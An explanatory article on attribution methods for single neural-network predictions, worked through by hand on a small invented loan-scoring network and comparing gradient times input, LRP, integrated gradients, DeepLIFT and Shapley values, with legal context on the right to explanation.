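# Explaining a Single Neural-Network Prediction: Tracing Contributions, Rules and Causes, and Testing Their Significance

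## What it means to explain one prediction

A neural network is a program that turns a list of numbers into an output through many small arithmetic steps. It usually learns the details of those steps from examples rather than having a programmer set them. Lenders use neural networks to score applicants, hospitals use them to read scans, and chatbots run on very large ones. Explaining one prediction means saying why a network produced a particular output for a particular input, such as why an applicant got a certain credit score. Researchers call this a *local explanation*. A *global explanation* describes how the network behaves over all inputs, or over a whole class of them. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020) places "semi-local" explanations, which cover a group of similar inputs, somewhere between the two.

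Much of the demand for local explanations comes from people affected by a decision. In Austria, a mobile phone operator turned a customer away because an automated assessment had rated the customer's credit as too weak. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, announced the court's ruling that the customer has a right to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision.

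### How a feedforward network computes

The feedforward network is the basic design, and larger systems use it as a building block. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes it as an input layer, which holds the features (the facts about the case at hand), followed by one or more hidden layers and an output layer. Each layer after the first consists of *units*, which many papers call neurons. A unit is one number that the network computes on the way to its output, and the unit's value on a given input is its *activation*.

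To compute a unit, the network multiplies each number from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the *bias*. A positive weight means that a larger incoming number raises the sum, and a negative weight means that it lowers the sum. The result then goes through an activation function. A very common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

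Positive sums pass through unchanged and negative sums become zero. Without this step, a second layer would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum. The step lets a unit stay at zero for some inputs and respond to others, so the calculations that affect the result may differ from one applicant to the next. This is one reason a local explanation can be useful even when a decent global one exists.

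During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the correct answers and adjusts the weights and biases to reduce the error. After training, the weights and biases are fixed, and the network computes each prediction in one run from inputs to output, called a *forward pass*.

### The loan network

An invented example is small enough to compute by hand. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three yes-or-no facts, each coded as 1 or 0: x1 (missed payments), x2 (high debt) and x3 (steady income). The network, call it the loan network, has three hidden units and one output, the score y:

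h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h3 = ReLU(x3)

y = h1 − h2 − 0.4 h3

The weights from x1 and x2 into h1 and h2 are all 1, and h2 has a bias of −1. The output has weights 1, −1 and −0.4 and no ReLU, so the score y can be negative. A high score means high risk, and the bank refuses the loan when y is above 0.5.

Take an applicant with missed payments, high debt and a steady income, written (1, 1, 1). The forward pass goes as follows:

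- h1 = ReLU(1 + 1) = 2
- h2 = ReLU(1 + 1 − 1) = 1
- h3 = ReLU(1) = 1
- y = 2 − 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.6

Since 0.6 is above 0.5, the bank refuses. Three yes-or-no inputs allow only eight possible applicants, so the network's entire behaviour fits in a table.

| x1 missed payments | x2 high debt | x3 steady income | h1 | h2 | h3 | y | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
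| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.4 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | refuse |

The network is easy to explain globally. The bank refuses anyone with missed payments, high debt or both. The unit h1 counts these bad marks, and h2 subtracts one when there are two, so a second bad mark does not raise the score. Steady income lowers the score by 0.4 but never changes the decision.

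That leaves the local question. Why did the bank refuse this applicant?

### Contribution, rule and cause

One kind of answer gives amounts, called *contributions*. A contribution is the share of an output, or of its difference from some baseline output, that a method credits to a feature or a unit. An applicant with none of the three features scores 0, so for (1, 1, 1) there are 0.6 points to account for. Steady income gets −0.4, which is uncontroversial here because x3 affects the score only through h3. Missed payments and high debt together account for the remaining +1, but how to divide it between them is much less obvious, and different methods divide it differently.

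Another kind of answer is a *rule*, an if-then statement about input values or activations. El Mekkaoui and colleagues give an example of the form "if x1 and not x2 and x5, then class 1". For the loan network, "if there are missed payments, then refuse" is true of all four applicants with missed payments, and "if there is high debt, then refuse" is true of every applicant with high debt. Both rules cover the applicant, and neither involves an amount.

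A *cause*, finally, has to do with what would have been different. Strike out the missed payments and the applicant becomes (0, 1, 1), who scores 0.6, and the bank still refuses. Strike out the high debt instead and the score is again 0.6. Strike out both and it drops to −0.4, and the bank approves. So neither bad mark made the difference alone, though the pair did. (Philosophers and computer scientists have worked out exact definitions of an "actual cause" to deal with cases like this one.)

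The difference between these answers matters in practice. Suppose the bank gives the applicant the rule about missed payments. The applicant clears the arrears, applies again, and is refused with exactly the same score. The rule was correct, but it didn't show what the applicant needed to change. A list of contributions that credited half a point to missed payments would have misled the applicant in the same way.

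Zhang and colleagues' survey ranks types of explanation by explanatory power and places rules at the top, well above contributions, because rules are explicit. A rule is already a sentence, while a person looking at a heat map over an image has to supply one, such as "the model made this prediction because of that part". Rules are indeed more explicit in form, but an explicit statement can still leave out what a person most wants to know, as the loan network's two rules do.

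Courts have also asked for different kinds of explanation. In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on four complaints against the credit bureau SCHUFA. According to *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026), the bureau must disclose the rating it gave to each kind of data and the relative weight of those ratings, provided that a company's decision about the person actually turned on the score. That is close to a request for contributions. In the Austrian case, the European court leaned towards causes, asking how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result.

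A further question, that of *significance*, is whether an effect could be due to chance. A single forward pass of the loan network involves no chance, so removing this applicant's steady income raises the score by 0.4 every time. Chance matters when a researcher estimates an average effect from a sample of applicants, or searches through thousands of units and reports the one with the strongest link to the output, since some unit will always rank first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper collects evidence that several popular explanation methods produce plausible results even on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Finding a contribution, a rule or a cause does not by itself address this problem,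 which is why researchers use statistical tests and their p-values.

### Interventions, and the network as a causal model

Striking out the missed payments was an *intervention*, which means setting an input, an activation or a connection to a chosen value and recomputing everything that depends on it. It is usually written do(x1 = 0), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. One can also intervene on hidden units. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), do(h2 = 0) leaves h1 at 2 and h3 at 1, since neither depends on h2, and the score becomes 2 − 0 − 0.4 = 1.6. No row of the table has this score. An intervention inside a network can produce a state that no real input would produce, which matters when interpreting the result.

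In *Neural Network Attributions*, Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019) define the *individual causal effect* of such a change as the output with the intervention minus the output without it. For this applicant, do(x3 = 0) has an effect of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and do(x1 = 0) has an effect of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. They warn that individual effects alone can hide a feature's real importance when features interact, as happens in the loan network. Removing the missed payments has no effect here only because the high debt is enough to keep the output the same.

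The *average causal effect* of a yes-or-no feature is the mean output after setting it to 1, minus the mean output after setting it to 0. Suppose the other two inputs are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The mean score is then 0.8 under do(x1 = 1) and 0.3 under do(x1 = 0), so the average causal effect is 0.5. Missed payments matter quite a lot across applicants in general, but removing them would not have helped this applicant, so the average effect does not explain this refusal.

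Interventions have a precise meaning within a *structural causal model*. The model consists of exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes. To intervene on an endogenous variable is to replace its equation with a constant and leave all the other equations unchanged.

A feedforward network easily fits this description. Chattopadhyay and colleagues were early to state this view, and they credited Kocaoglu and colleagues (2017) with modelling networks as causal graphs before them. Their proof is short. Each unit is a function of the units in the layer before it, so these functions can serve as the structural equations. The inputs have no earlier layer, so the proof treats them as functions of outside factors. In the loan network, those factors are whatever caused the applicant's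 missed payments, high debt and steady income, and the four equations above determine the remaining values.

They also show that one can substitute the hidden units away. For the loan network this gives a single equation:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) − 0.4 ReLU(x3)

The shorter model gives the same result as the full model for any change to the inputs. But it omits h2, so following a prediction step by step requires the full model.

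A researcher who studies a neural network has every equation and can set any value, whereas in medicine or economics the equations are unknown, experiments are expensive, and nobody can rerun last year with the same patient and a different drug. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that a small feedforward network has no hidden noise, so the same input and the same intervention always give the same activations and the same output. The researcher can therefore compute what would have happened to this very applicant. Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024) build a method on this in *Neural Networks Decoded*. They replace chosen input features with a neutral baseline value, run the network again, and compare the activations at every layer and the final output.

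The causal model describes the network, not the applicant's life. Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the input features do not cause one another, although they may share a common cause. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) adopts their view of the network and adds the effects of one input on another. High debt may well lead to missed payments, so a person who had never run up the debt might never have missed one. But the intervention do(x2 = 0) leaves x1 at 1, because the loan network has no equation linking x1 to x2.

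### Why the equations do not settle what to report

The four equations and the table fully describe how the loan network computes, but they would be a poor answer to an applicant who asks "why?". For a network with millions of weights, such a description would be no answer at all. Under the European judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies the right to an explanation.

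Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that understanding a network requires a compressed description of how it works. A researcher can have access to every weight and elementary operation of an image classifier without grasping how it tells a cat from a dog. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough to play it without ever losing. Nobody has found a short set of rules for Go, and Lillicrap and Kording suspect that networks which deal with a complicated world are more like Go. They are pessimistic about compressing a whole trained network, but a single prediction is a smaller thing to explain and may have a short explanation even when the network has none.

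Running more interventions will not by itself produce that account. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on individual units reveals a causal link to every unit downstream, which just reproduces the network's architecture. In the loan network, enough interventions on x1 would show that it feeds h1 and h2, and that these feed y, but this is already clear from the equations. Interventions on one applicant are more informative, since do(x1 = 0) moves h1 from 2 to 1 and h2 from 1 to 0 without changing the score. But even a full record of such results would still have to be turned into an explanation.

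A structural causal model does not define "the cause" of an event, as Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026) note in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*. They adopt a definition from the literature on actual causation and compute every minimal cause of a prediction. In 68.7% of their test cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a related problem inside networks called *overdetermination*, where several distinct mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. Different and even incompatible explanations can then fit equally well. The loan network has a mild form of this at its inputs, since either bad mark is enough for a refusal.

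The choice of explanation therefore depends on the question. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed research from philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to each other. He adopts a definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else. They rarely expect the complete cause, and pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), the answer to "why a refusal instead of an approval?" is the missed payments and the high debt together. The answer to "why a score of 0.6 instead of 1?" is the steady income, which is not part of the first answer. A definite contrast makes explaining easier because, as *Explainable AI* (2017) notes, one only needs to understand the difference between the two cases, without listing all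 the causes.

American credit rules give a practical example of this choice. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the US consumer finance regulator's official commentary on refusal notices, requires a lender to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, and suggests that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender scored. The commentary describes two methods for choosing them. A lender may pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. The commentary accepts either method, although they can produce different reasons for the same refusal from the same scoring system.

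## Computing how much each input and unit contributed

How much each input or unit contributed to a neural network's output depends on the comparison chosen, just as a lender's reasons for refusing a loan do. Before calculating contributions, a researcher has to choose the comparison, the output to explain, and the inputs or units that should share the credit.

### Choosing the output, the baseline and the parts

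The loan network has two outputs to explain, the score and the bank's decision. Steady income contributes to the score but never to the decision.

A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a raw number for each class, called a *logit*, and a final function (a sigmoid for one class, a softmax for several) converts the logits into probabilities. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, recommend explaining the logit rather than the probability. Suppose the logit is x1 + x2, and both features are 0 in the baseline, where the probability is 0.5. With x1 at 50 and x2 at 0, the probability is practically 1, and x1 gets credit for the whole increase of about 0.5. With both features at 100, the increase is still about 0.5 but the two features share it equally, so x1's contribution falls to 0.25 even though its value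 has doubled. Measured on the logit, x1 contributes 50 in the first case and 100 in the second.

The *baseline input* is the input with which the explained one is compared. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, advise choosing one that the network scores near zero and that carries no signal, such as a black image for an object recogniser. Both conditions matter because a photo of a microscope could be slightly altered to score zero for "elephant", and if it were used as the baseline, traces of the alteration would appear in the explanation. Shrikumar and colleagues give looser advice, which is to choose whatever one wants to measure differences against. For DNA sequences, they used the expected frequencies of the four letters or averaged over shuffled copies of the sequence.

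Loan data has no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for image models. The input (0, 0, 0) scores 0, but it also describes a real kind of applicant, one with no missed payments, no high debt and no steady income. Other baselines are just as reasonable. The input (0, 1, 1) is the applicant being explained without the missed payments, and (0, 0, 1) is that applicant without the missed payments or the high debt.

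Finally, the parts may be inputs, units or groups. The three hidden units contribute 2, −1 and −0.4 to the applicant's score. Finding these contributions takes no special method because the output is a weighted sum of the units. Grouping helps when features overlap, because nobody has to decide how to split their joint contribution. For example, "bad marks" as a single group contribute +1, measured from (0, 0, 0). Explaining a language model's prediction requires some grouping anyway, because a word enters the network as a long list of numbers (its *embedding*) and a contribution for each number would mean little to a reader.

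### Gradient times input

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias, each feature contributes its weight times its value. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, use this as their model of a good explanation, because the products add up to the output except for the bias. A neural network has no single weight for each feature. It does have a *gradient*, which gives the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes very slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradient times input puts the gradient in place of the weight:

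contribution of xi = xi × ∂y/∂xi

For the applicant (1, 1, 1), a slight increase in x1 raises h1 and h2 by the same amount. The output adds h1 and subtracts h2, so the score doesn't change and the gradient for x1 is 0. The gradient for x2 is 0 for the same reason, and the gradient for x3 is −0.4. The contributions are therefore 0, 0 and −0.4, which sum to −0.4, although the score is 0.6.

The missing +1 comes from the bias of h2. The bias is −1, and raising it by 1 would lower the score by 1, so its product is −1 × −1 = +1. In any ReLU network, the products for the inputs and all the biases add up exactly to the output, so gradient times input conserves the score only if the biases are included. This explains the refusal poorly, because it assigns a contribution to the bias, which is the same for every applicant, and none to the two bad marks, without which the bank would have approved the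 loan.

Shrikumar and colleagues call this problem *saturation*. One bad mark has already pushed the score as far as it can go, so small changes to the applicant's inputs don't change it, and the gradient doesn't show how it got there. Large networks saturate too. *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features*, a post on the Unofficial Google Data Science Blog by the inventors of integrated gradients, describes a photo that an image network labelled "fireboat" with a score of 0.999961. Gradient times input accounted for only 0.000046 of that score, and the pixels it highlighted lay under a nearby bridge. When the researchers darkened the photo step by step, the score barely changed until the image was at about a fifth of its original brightness.

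The gradient without the multiplication measures how much the output would change per unit of a small change in an input, rather than how much the input contributed. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two investments whose value in ten years is 1.05 × x1 + 10 × x2. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so an investor should put the next dollar into x2. But if the investor had already put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2, x1 would contribute $105,000 to the final capital and x2 only $10,000.

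### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, took a different route to contributions, usually known as LRP. They treat the output as a quantity to hand back through the network, one layer at a time. The output unit starts with a *relevance* equal to the score. Each unit j then passes its relevance Rj to the units i that feed it, in proportion to what each of them put into its sum:

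share of i in Rj = (zij / zj) × Rj

Here zij is the activation of i times the weight from i to j, and zj is the whole sum entering j, bias included. A unit's relevance is the total of the shares it receives from the layer above. For the applicant (1, 1, 1):

- The output has relevance 0.6. The hidden units put 2, −1 and −0.4 into its sum of 0.6, so they receive 2, −1 and −0.4.
- h1 passes its 2 to x1 and x2 equally, 1 each.
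- The sum entering h2 is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Its relevance of −1 therefore becomes −1 for x1, −1 for x2 and +1 for the bias.
- h3 passes its −0.4 to x3.

The totals are 0, 0 and −0.4, with +1 for the bias, the same as with gradient times input. Ancona and colleagues prove that the two methods always agree in networks whose only activation function is ReLU. LRP uses the ratio of a unit's output to its incoming sum, and for a ReLU that ratio equals the slope: 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in a different way. With sigmoid units, the ratio can become extremely large when the incoming sum is near zero, and Ancona and colleagues found that LRP's results were then no longer meaningful.

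LRP conserves relevance from layer to layer, apart from what the biases absorb or add. It also loses a little to ε, a small number that Bach and colleagues add to the denominator to prevent division by nearly zero (hence the name ε-LRP). They allow a bias's share to go back to the units that feed into the biased unit. If the +1 from h2's bias goes equally to x1 and x2, the contributions become 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4. So in this example, the credit that the bad marks receive depends on how one bias is distributed.

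Another version, the αβ-rule, handles positive and negative inputs to a unit separately and lets the researcher weight each side. The extreme setting ignores negative inputs. On the loan network, this setting sends the whole 0.6 to h1 and gives 0.3 to each bad mark and 0 to steady income. These numbers add up to the score, but they don't show that steady income lowered it.

LRP became popular because its maps showed which image features classifiers relied on. In Bach and colleagues' tests, blue sky seemed to count towards "aeroplane", while the tail of the plane consistently counted against it. Samek and colleagues recall a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag on the photos.

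### Integrated gradients

The darkened fireboat photos suggest a remedy for saturation. If the gradient at the input is uninformative because the function has gone flat, one can also look at the gradients on the way there. Sundararajan and colleagues' integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, averages each feature's gradient along the line, and multiplies by the feature's change:

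contribution of xi = (xi − xi′) × average of ∂y/∂xi along the line

The line from (0, 0, 0) to the applicant consists of the points (t, t, t), with t running from 0 to 1. In the first half, x1 + x2 is below 1, so h2 is off and the gradient for x1 is 1. In the second half, h2 is on and the gradient for x1 is 0. The gradient for x1 therefore averages 0.5, as does the gradient for x2. The gradient for x3 is −0.4 along the whole line. The contributions are 0.5, 0.5 and −0.4, which sum to 0.6.

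The contributions from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline, a property called *completeness*. In a large network, nobody computes the average gradient exactly. Sundararajan and colleagues add up gradients at 20 to 300 evenly spaced points, which usually brings the total contribution within 5% of the true difference, and recommend more points if the gap is larger. A translation network needed up to 1,000 points.

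They also used the method to find mistakes. A network that classified questions by answer type had learned to treat the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms received identical contributions despite being bonded to different neighbours, which led the researchers to a flaw in how the network combined its features.

With (0, 1, 1) as the baseline, only x1 changes along the line. Its gradient is 0 at every point because h1 and h2 rise together, so every contribution is 0. Completeness also holds here, since both applicants score 0.6 and there is no difference to divide.

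### DeepLIFT

Averaging over many points takes many runs of the network. DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one forward pass on the baseline, one on the explained input, and one backward pass. It records every unit's activation in both forward passes. Its *rescale rule* then replaces the slope of each activation function with a *multiplier*, the change in the unit's output between the two passes divided by the change in its incoming sum. DeepLIFT multiplies these multipliers along each path through the network and adds the products across paths, as backpropagation does with slopes.

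For the applicant and the baseline (0, 0, 0):

| Unit | Sum at baseline | Sum for applicant | Change in sum | Change in activation | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| h2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| h3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Missed payments reach the output through h1, with weight 1, and through h2, with weight −1. Their total multiplier is 1 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and since x1 changed by 1, their contribution is also 0.5. High debt contributes 0.5 and steady income −0.4. As with integrated gradients, DeepLIFT's contributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. Biases get no contribution because they have the same value for the input and the baseline.

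The agreement between the two methods on this applicant is typical. Ancona and colleagues compared them on several image and text classifiers and found a very high correlation, so DeepLIFT often serves as a fast approximation of the other method. DeepLIFT failed on a recurrent text network with some units that multiply their inputs, where its contributions no longer summed to the difference.

Sundararajan and colleagues have a more basic objection. DeepLIFT can give different contributions for two networks that compute exactly the same function. Their example is a pair of networks:

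f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both f and g give 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns 1.5 to x1 and −0.5 to x2 in both. DeepLIFT gives the same numbers for f, but 2 and −1 for g. This difference is a fault if contributions are supposed to describe the decision, because the wiring shouldn't matter then. Different contributions may well be justified if they are supposed to describe the route a signal took through the units.

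### One applicant, several correct answers

| Method | Baseline | Missed payments | High debt | Steady income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input, ε-LRP | none chosen | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 (a bias has +1) |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | (0, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

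All of these rows are arithmetically correct. The zeros in the top row show that slightly more or slightly less debt would not change this applicant's score. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), the numbers divide up the applicant's whole score. The baseline (0, 0, 1) comes closest to explaining why the applicant was refused rather than approved, because it compares the applicant with someone who has the same income and got the loan. The zeros in the bottom row show that clearing the arrears would not have helped.

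Ancona and colleagues explain why no method can combine all of this in one list. Ideally, the contributions of any set of features would add up to the change in output from removing that set. In the loan network, each bad mark would have to get 0, because removing it alone changes nothing. But removing both lowers the score by 1, so their contributions would also have to add up to 1, which is impossible. One number per feature can't show how features combine. They prove that the methods they studied meet this ideal for sets of every size only when the network behaves like a linear model, in which case the methods all give the same contributions.

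### Shapley values

The two bad marks overlap completely, and an equal split looks fair. *Shapley values*, from game theory, give a general reason for it. Start from the baseline and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, in some order. Each feature gets the change in output at the moment it switches. Then average over all possible orders:

contribution of xi = average over all orders of (output just after xi switches − output just before)

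Three features can be added in six orders. Whichever of missed payments and high debt is added first raises the score by 1, and the other then adds nothing. Each comes before the other in three of the six orders. Steady income lowers the score by 0.4 regardless of its position. The average contributions are therefore 0.5 for missed payments, 0.5 for high debt and −0.4 for steady income, the same as for integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0, 0).

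This calculation doesn't use gradients, so it also works on the decision itself. If a refusal is coded as 1 and an approval as 0, the Shapley values are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. A gradient would be useless here because it is zero everywhere except at the cutoff.

Shapley values and integrated gradients can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of min(x1, x2), the smaller of two numbers, with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). On the straight line between them, x1 is always the smaller, so integrated gradients credits x1 with the full 1. Shapley values average over both orders of switching the features from baseline to input. Whichever feature switches last raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so each gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either result. Lowering x2 from 3 to 2 would not change the output, which supports integrated gradients,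 but setting x2 to its baseline of 0 would reduce the output to 0, which supports Shapley values.

Shrikumar and colleagues agree with Shapley in this case. The rescale rule also gives all the credit to the smaller number, so they offer an alternative, RevealCancel, which splits the credit for a minimum equally. It averages the effect of a unit's positive inputs with and without its negative inputs, and does the same for the negative inputs. They trained a network on simulated DNA to detect, among other things, whether two short patterns were both present. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and the rescale rule sometimes gave one of the patterns no credit or negative credit, and using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. RevealCancel also did best at choosing which pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another. In that test integrated gradients did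 no better than gradient times input, and they concluded that saturation is probably uncommon in networks for such simple images.

Some researchers have tried to justify a choice of method by listing basic requirements, or axioms, that it should satisfy. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients treats interchangeable features alike. Averaging over several paths, as Shapley values do, also satisfies their requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) repaired these claims with four different sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. The proofs show which assumptions lead to integrated gradients, but not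 that a lender or a doctor should accept those assumptions.

Shapley values are hard to use in practice because they take so much computation. The number of orders grows very quickly with the number of features, and for an image of 100 by 100 pixels even a single order requires 10,000 runs of the network. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a widely used family of approximations, some of which sample combinations of features. It usually compares a prediction with the average prediction rather than with a single baseline. If the eight possible loan applicants are equally common, the average score is 0.55, and the applicant's 0.6 is only 0.05 above it. When the features that have not yet switched take their values from randomly drawn applicants, the Shapley values are 0.125 for each bad mark and −0.2 for steady income. The bad marks look far less important than before because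 most applicants have at least one and the average score is already high enough for a refusal. Mixing features from different people can also create applicants who would never exist, which becomes a serious problem when features depend on one another.

### Following the input forwards

Some new ways of computing contributions lead back to the older formulas. *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) presents NNexplainer, which works from the inputs towards the output. For each unit, it keeps a list of how much of the unit's value came from each feature. At every layer, it multiplies the lists by the weights, adds them up, and scales the result by the unit's *transformation rate*, which is its output divided by its incoming sum.

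Oh tested NNexplainer on a network that predicts Boston house prices from 13 features. For one case, the network predicted a price of 29.06 thousand dollars, and the contributions added up to this figure. The average number of rooms contributed +71.67, more than twice the predicted price, and the pupil-teacher ratio contributed −24.98. Oh also ran SHAP on the same case, starting from an average prediction of 23.177. The share of lower-status residents raised the predicted price by 2.14 in SHAP but lowered it by 8.56 in NNexplainer.

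Both calculations may be correct despite their different signs. In this dataset, a high share of lower-status residents goes with low prices. The share in this case, 7.53%, was probably below average, so it is an advantage compared with the average case but a drawback compared with the lowest value in the data, which Oh's scaling set to 0. Oh warns that the two kinds of contribution have different meanings, but a reader who saw only one of the charts could not notice the difference.

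Oh's conclusion that this method makes a neural network "no longer a black box" goes too far. The transformation rate is the same ratio that Ancona and colleagues identified in ε-LRP. For ReLU units, and for the "leaky" variant in Oh's network, it equals the slope, so NNexplainer amounts to gradient times input computed in the opposite direction. The algorithm also has no term for biases. With the bias included in h2's sum, the applicant (1, 1, 1) again gets 0, 0 and −0.4, and the contributions no longer add up to the score. NNexplainer is quick, needs only the trained weights, and gives the same answer every time, whereas SHAP's results can vary from run to run because it uses sampling. So far, NNexplainer handles only tabular data.

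### Playing the network backwards

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) aims to describe the older backward methods in a common form and improve on them. It turns the backward pass into a game between two players that starts at the output and moves towards the inputs. At each unit, the player whose turn it is stops or continues, and a move along a negative weight hands the turn to the opponent. An input's contribution is the total weight of the routes that reach it on the first player's turn, minus the total weight of those that reach it on the opponent's turn.

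In the simpler version, the Stopping Game, play moves to an earlier unit with a probability proportional to the size of the connecting weight, and optimal play yields exactly the gradient. For the applicant (1, 1, 1), routes from the output to x1 through h1 have a total weight of 1 for the first player. Routes through h2 cross a negative weight, so their total of 1 counts for the opponent. The difference is 0, which is the gradient for missed payments, but the game also shows the two routes that cancelled. In the Routing Game, the players favour routes that carried more of the signal on this input, and a *temperature* controls how strongly. At temperature 1, the result is the αβ-rule of LRP. Lower temperatures concentrate the credit on the strongest routes, and another setting makes the players avoid routes that react strongly to noise.

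The researchers tested the games on ImageNet-S, a set of photos in which the objects are exactly outlined. They used 50 classes, tuned each method's settings on 50 images and compared the methods on 565 others. The network was ViT-B/16, an image classifier built on the transformer, the design also used in language models. One measure was how much of the credit fell inside the object's outline. The tuned Routing Game scored 0.711, and the best existing method, a version of LRP, scored 0.644. At temperature 1 and without the adjustments, the Routing Game scored 0.509. The tuned game took 0.17 seconds per image, while a sampling version of SHAP took 6.71 seconds even with the image divided into only 80 patches.

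Its results on the other measures were worse. The researchers also changed the most highly credited pixels first and recorded how quickly the network's output fell, where a lower score means a better explanation. A version of LRP designed for transformers scored 6.43 and the tuned game 7.48. Settings chosen specifically for this test lowered the game's score to 6.78, still worse than LRP's. The sharper maps were also less stable. A measure of how much they change when the image changes slightly rose from 0.166 at temperature 1 to 0.729.

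The pixel test is more relevant than the outline test for explaining a prediction, because an outline shows where a person sees the object, and the network may rely on something else. Bach and colleagues' aeroplane classifier apparently used the sky, so a map that put all the credit on the plane would have scored well on the outline test but misrepresented the network. The paper acknowledges that sharper routing can remove evidence the network used.

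The record of routes may be more useful than the sharper maps. When the researchers replaced the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer, the map from the Routing Game at temperature 1 still resembled the original (a rank correlation of 0.454), but the distribution of routes differed from the original about as much as a fully random network's did. A map of the inputs can thus look much the same after the calculation behind it has changed completely, which is one reason to trace the steps inside a network, as attribution graphs do for language models. The exact results for the games cover ReLU networks. For transformers, they hold only if the attention pattern, which controls how information moves between parts of the input, is fixed at its values for that image. The contributions then leave out why the network attended to those parts.

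## Tracing the steps behind a language model's answer

A language model reads text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks, and predicts the next token one at a time. Contributions can show which tokens of the prompt mattered most, but not what the model did with them. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024, answers "Austin". It may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas or memorised a similar sentence. In either case, "Dallas" and "capital" could have the largest contributions. An *attribution graph* traces the internal steps between the prompt and the answer, which can help to distinguish these two possibilities.

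### Inside a language model

Each token enters the model as an embedding. For every position, the model keeps a list of numbers called the *residual stream*, and each layer adds its result to this list. *Attention* layers move information between positions, and the attention pattern for each input determines how much information each position receives from earlier ones. *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) layers work on one position at a time and consist of units much like those in the loan network. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final position into a logit for every possible next token.

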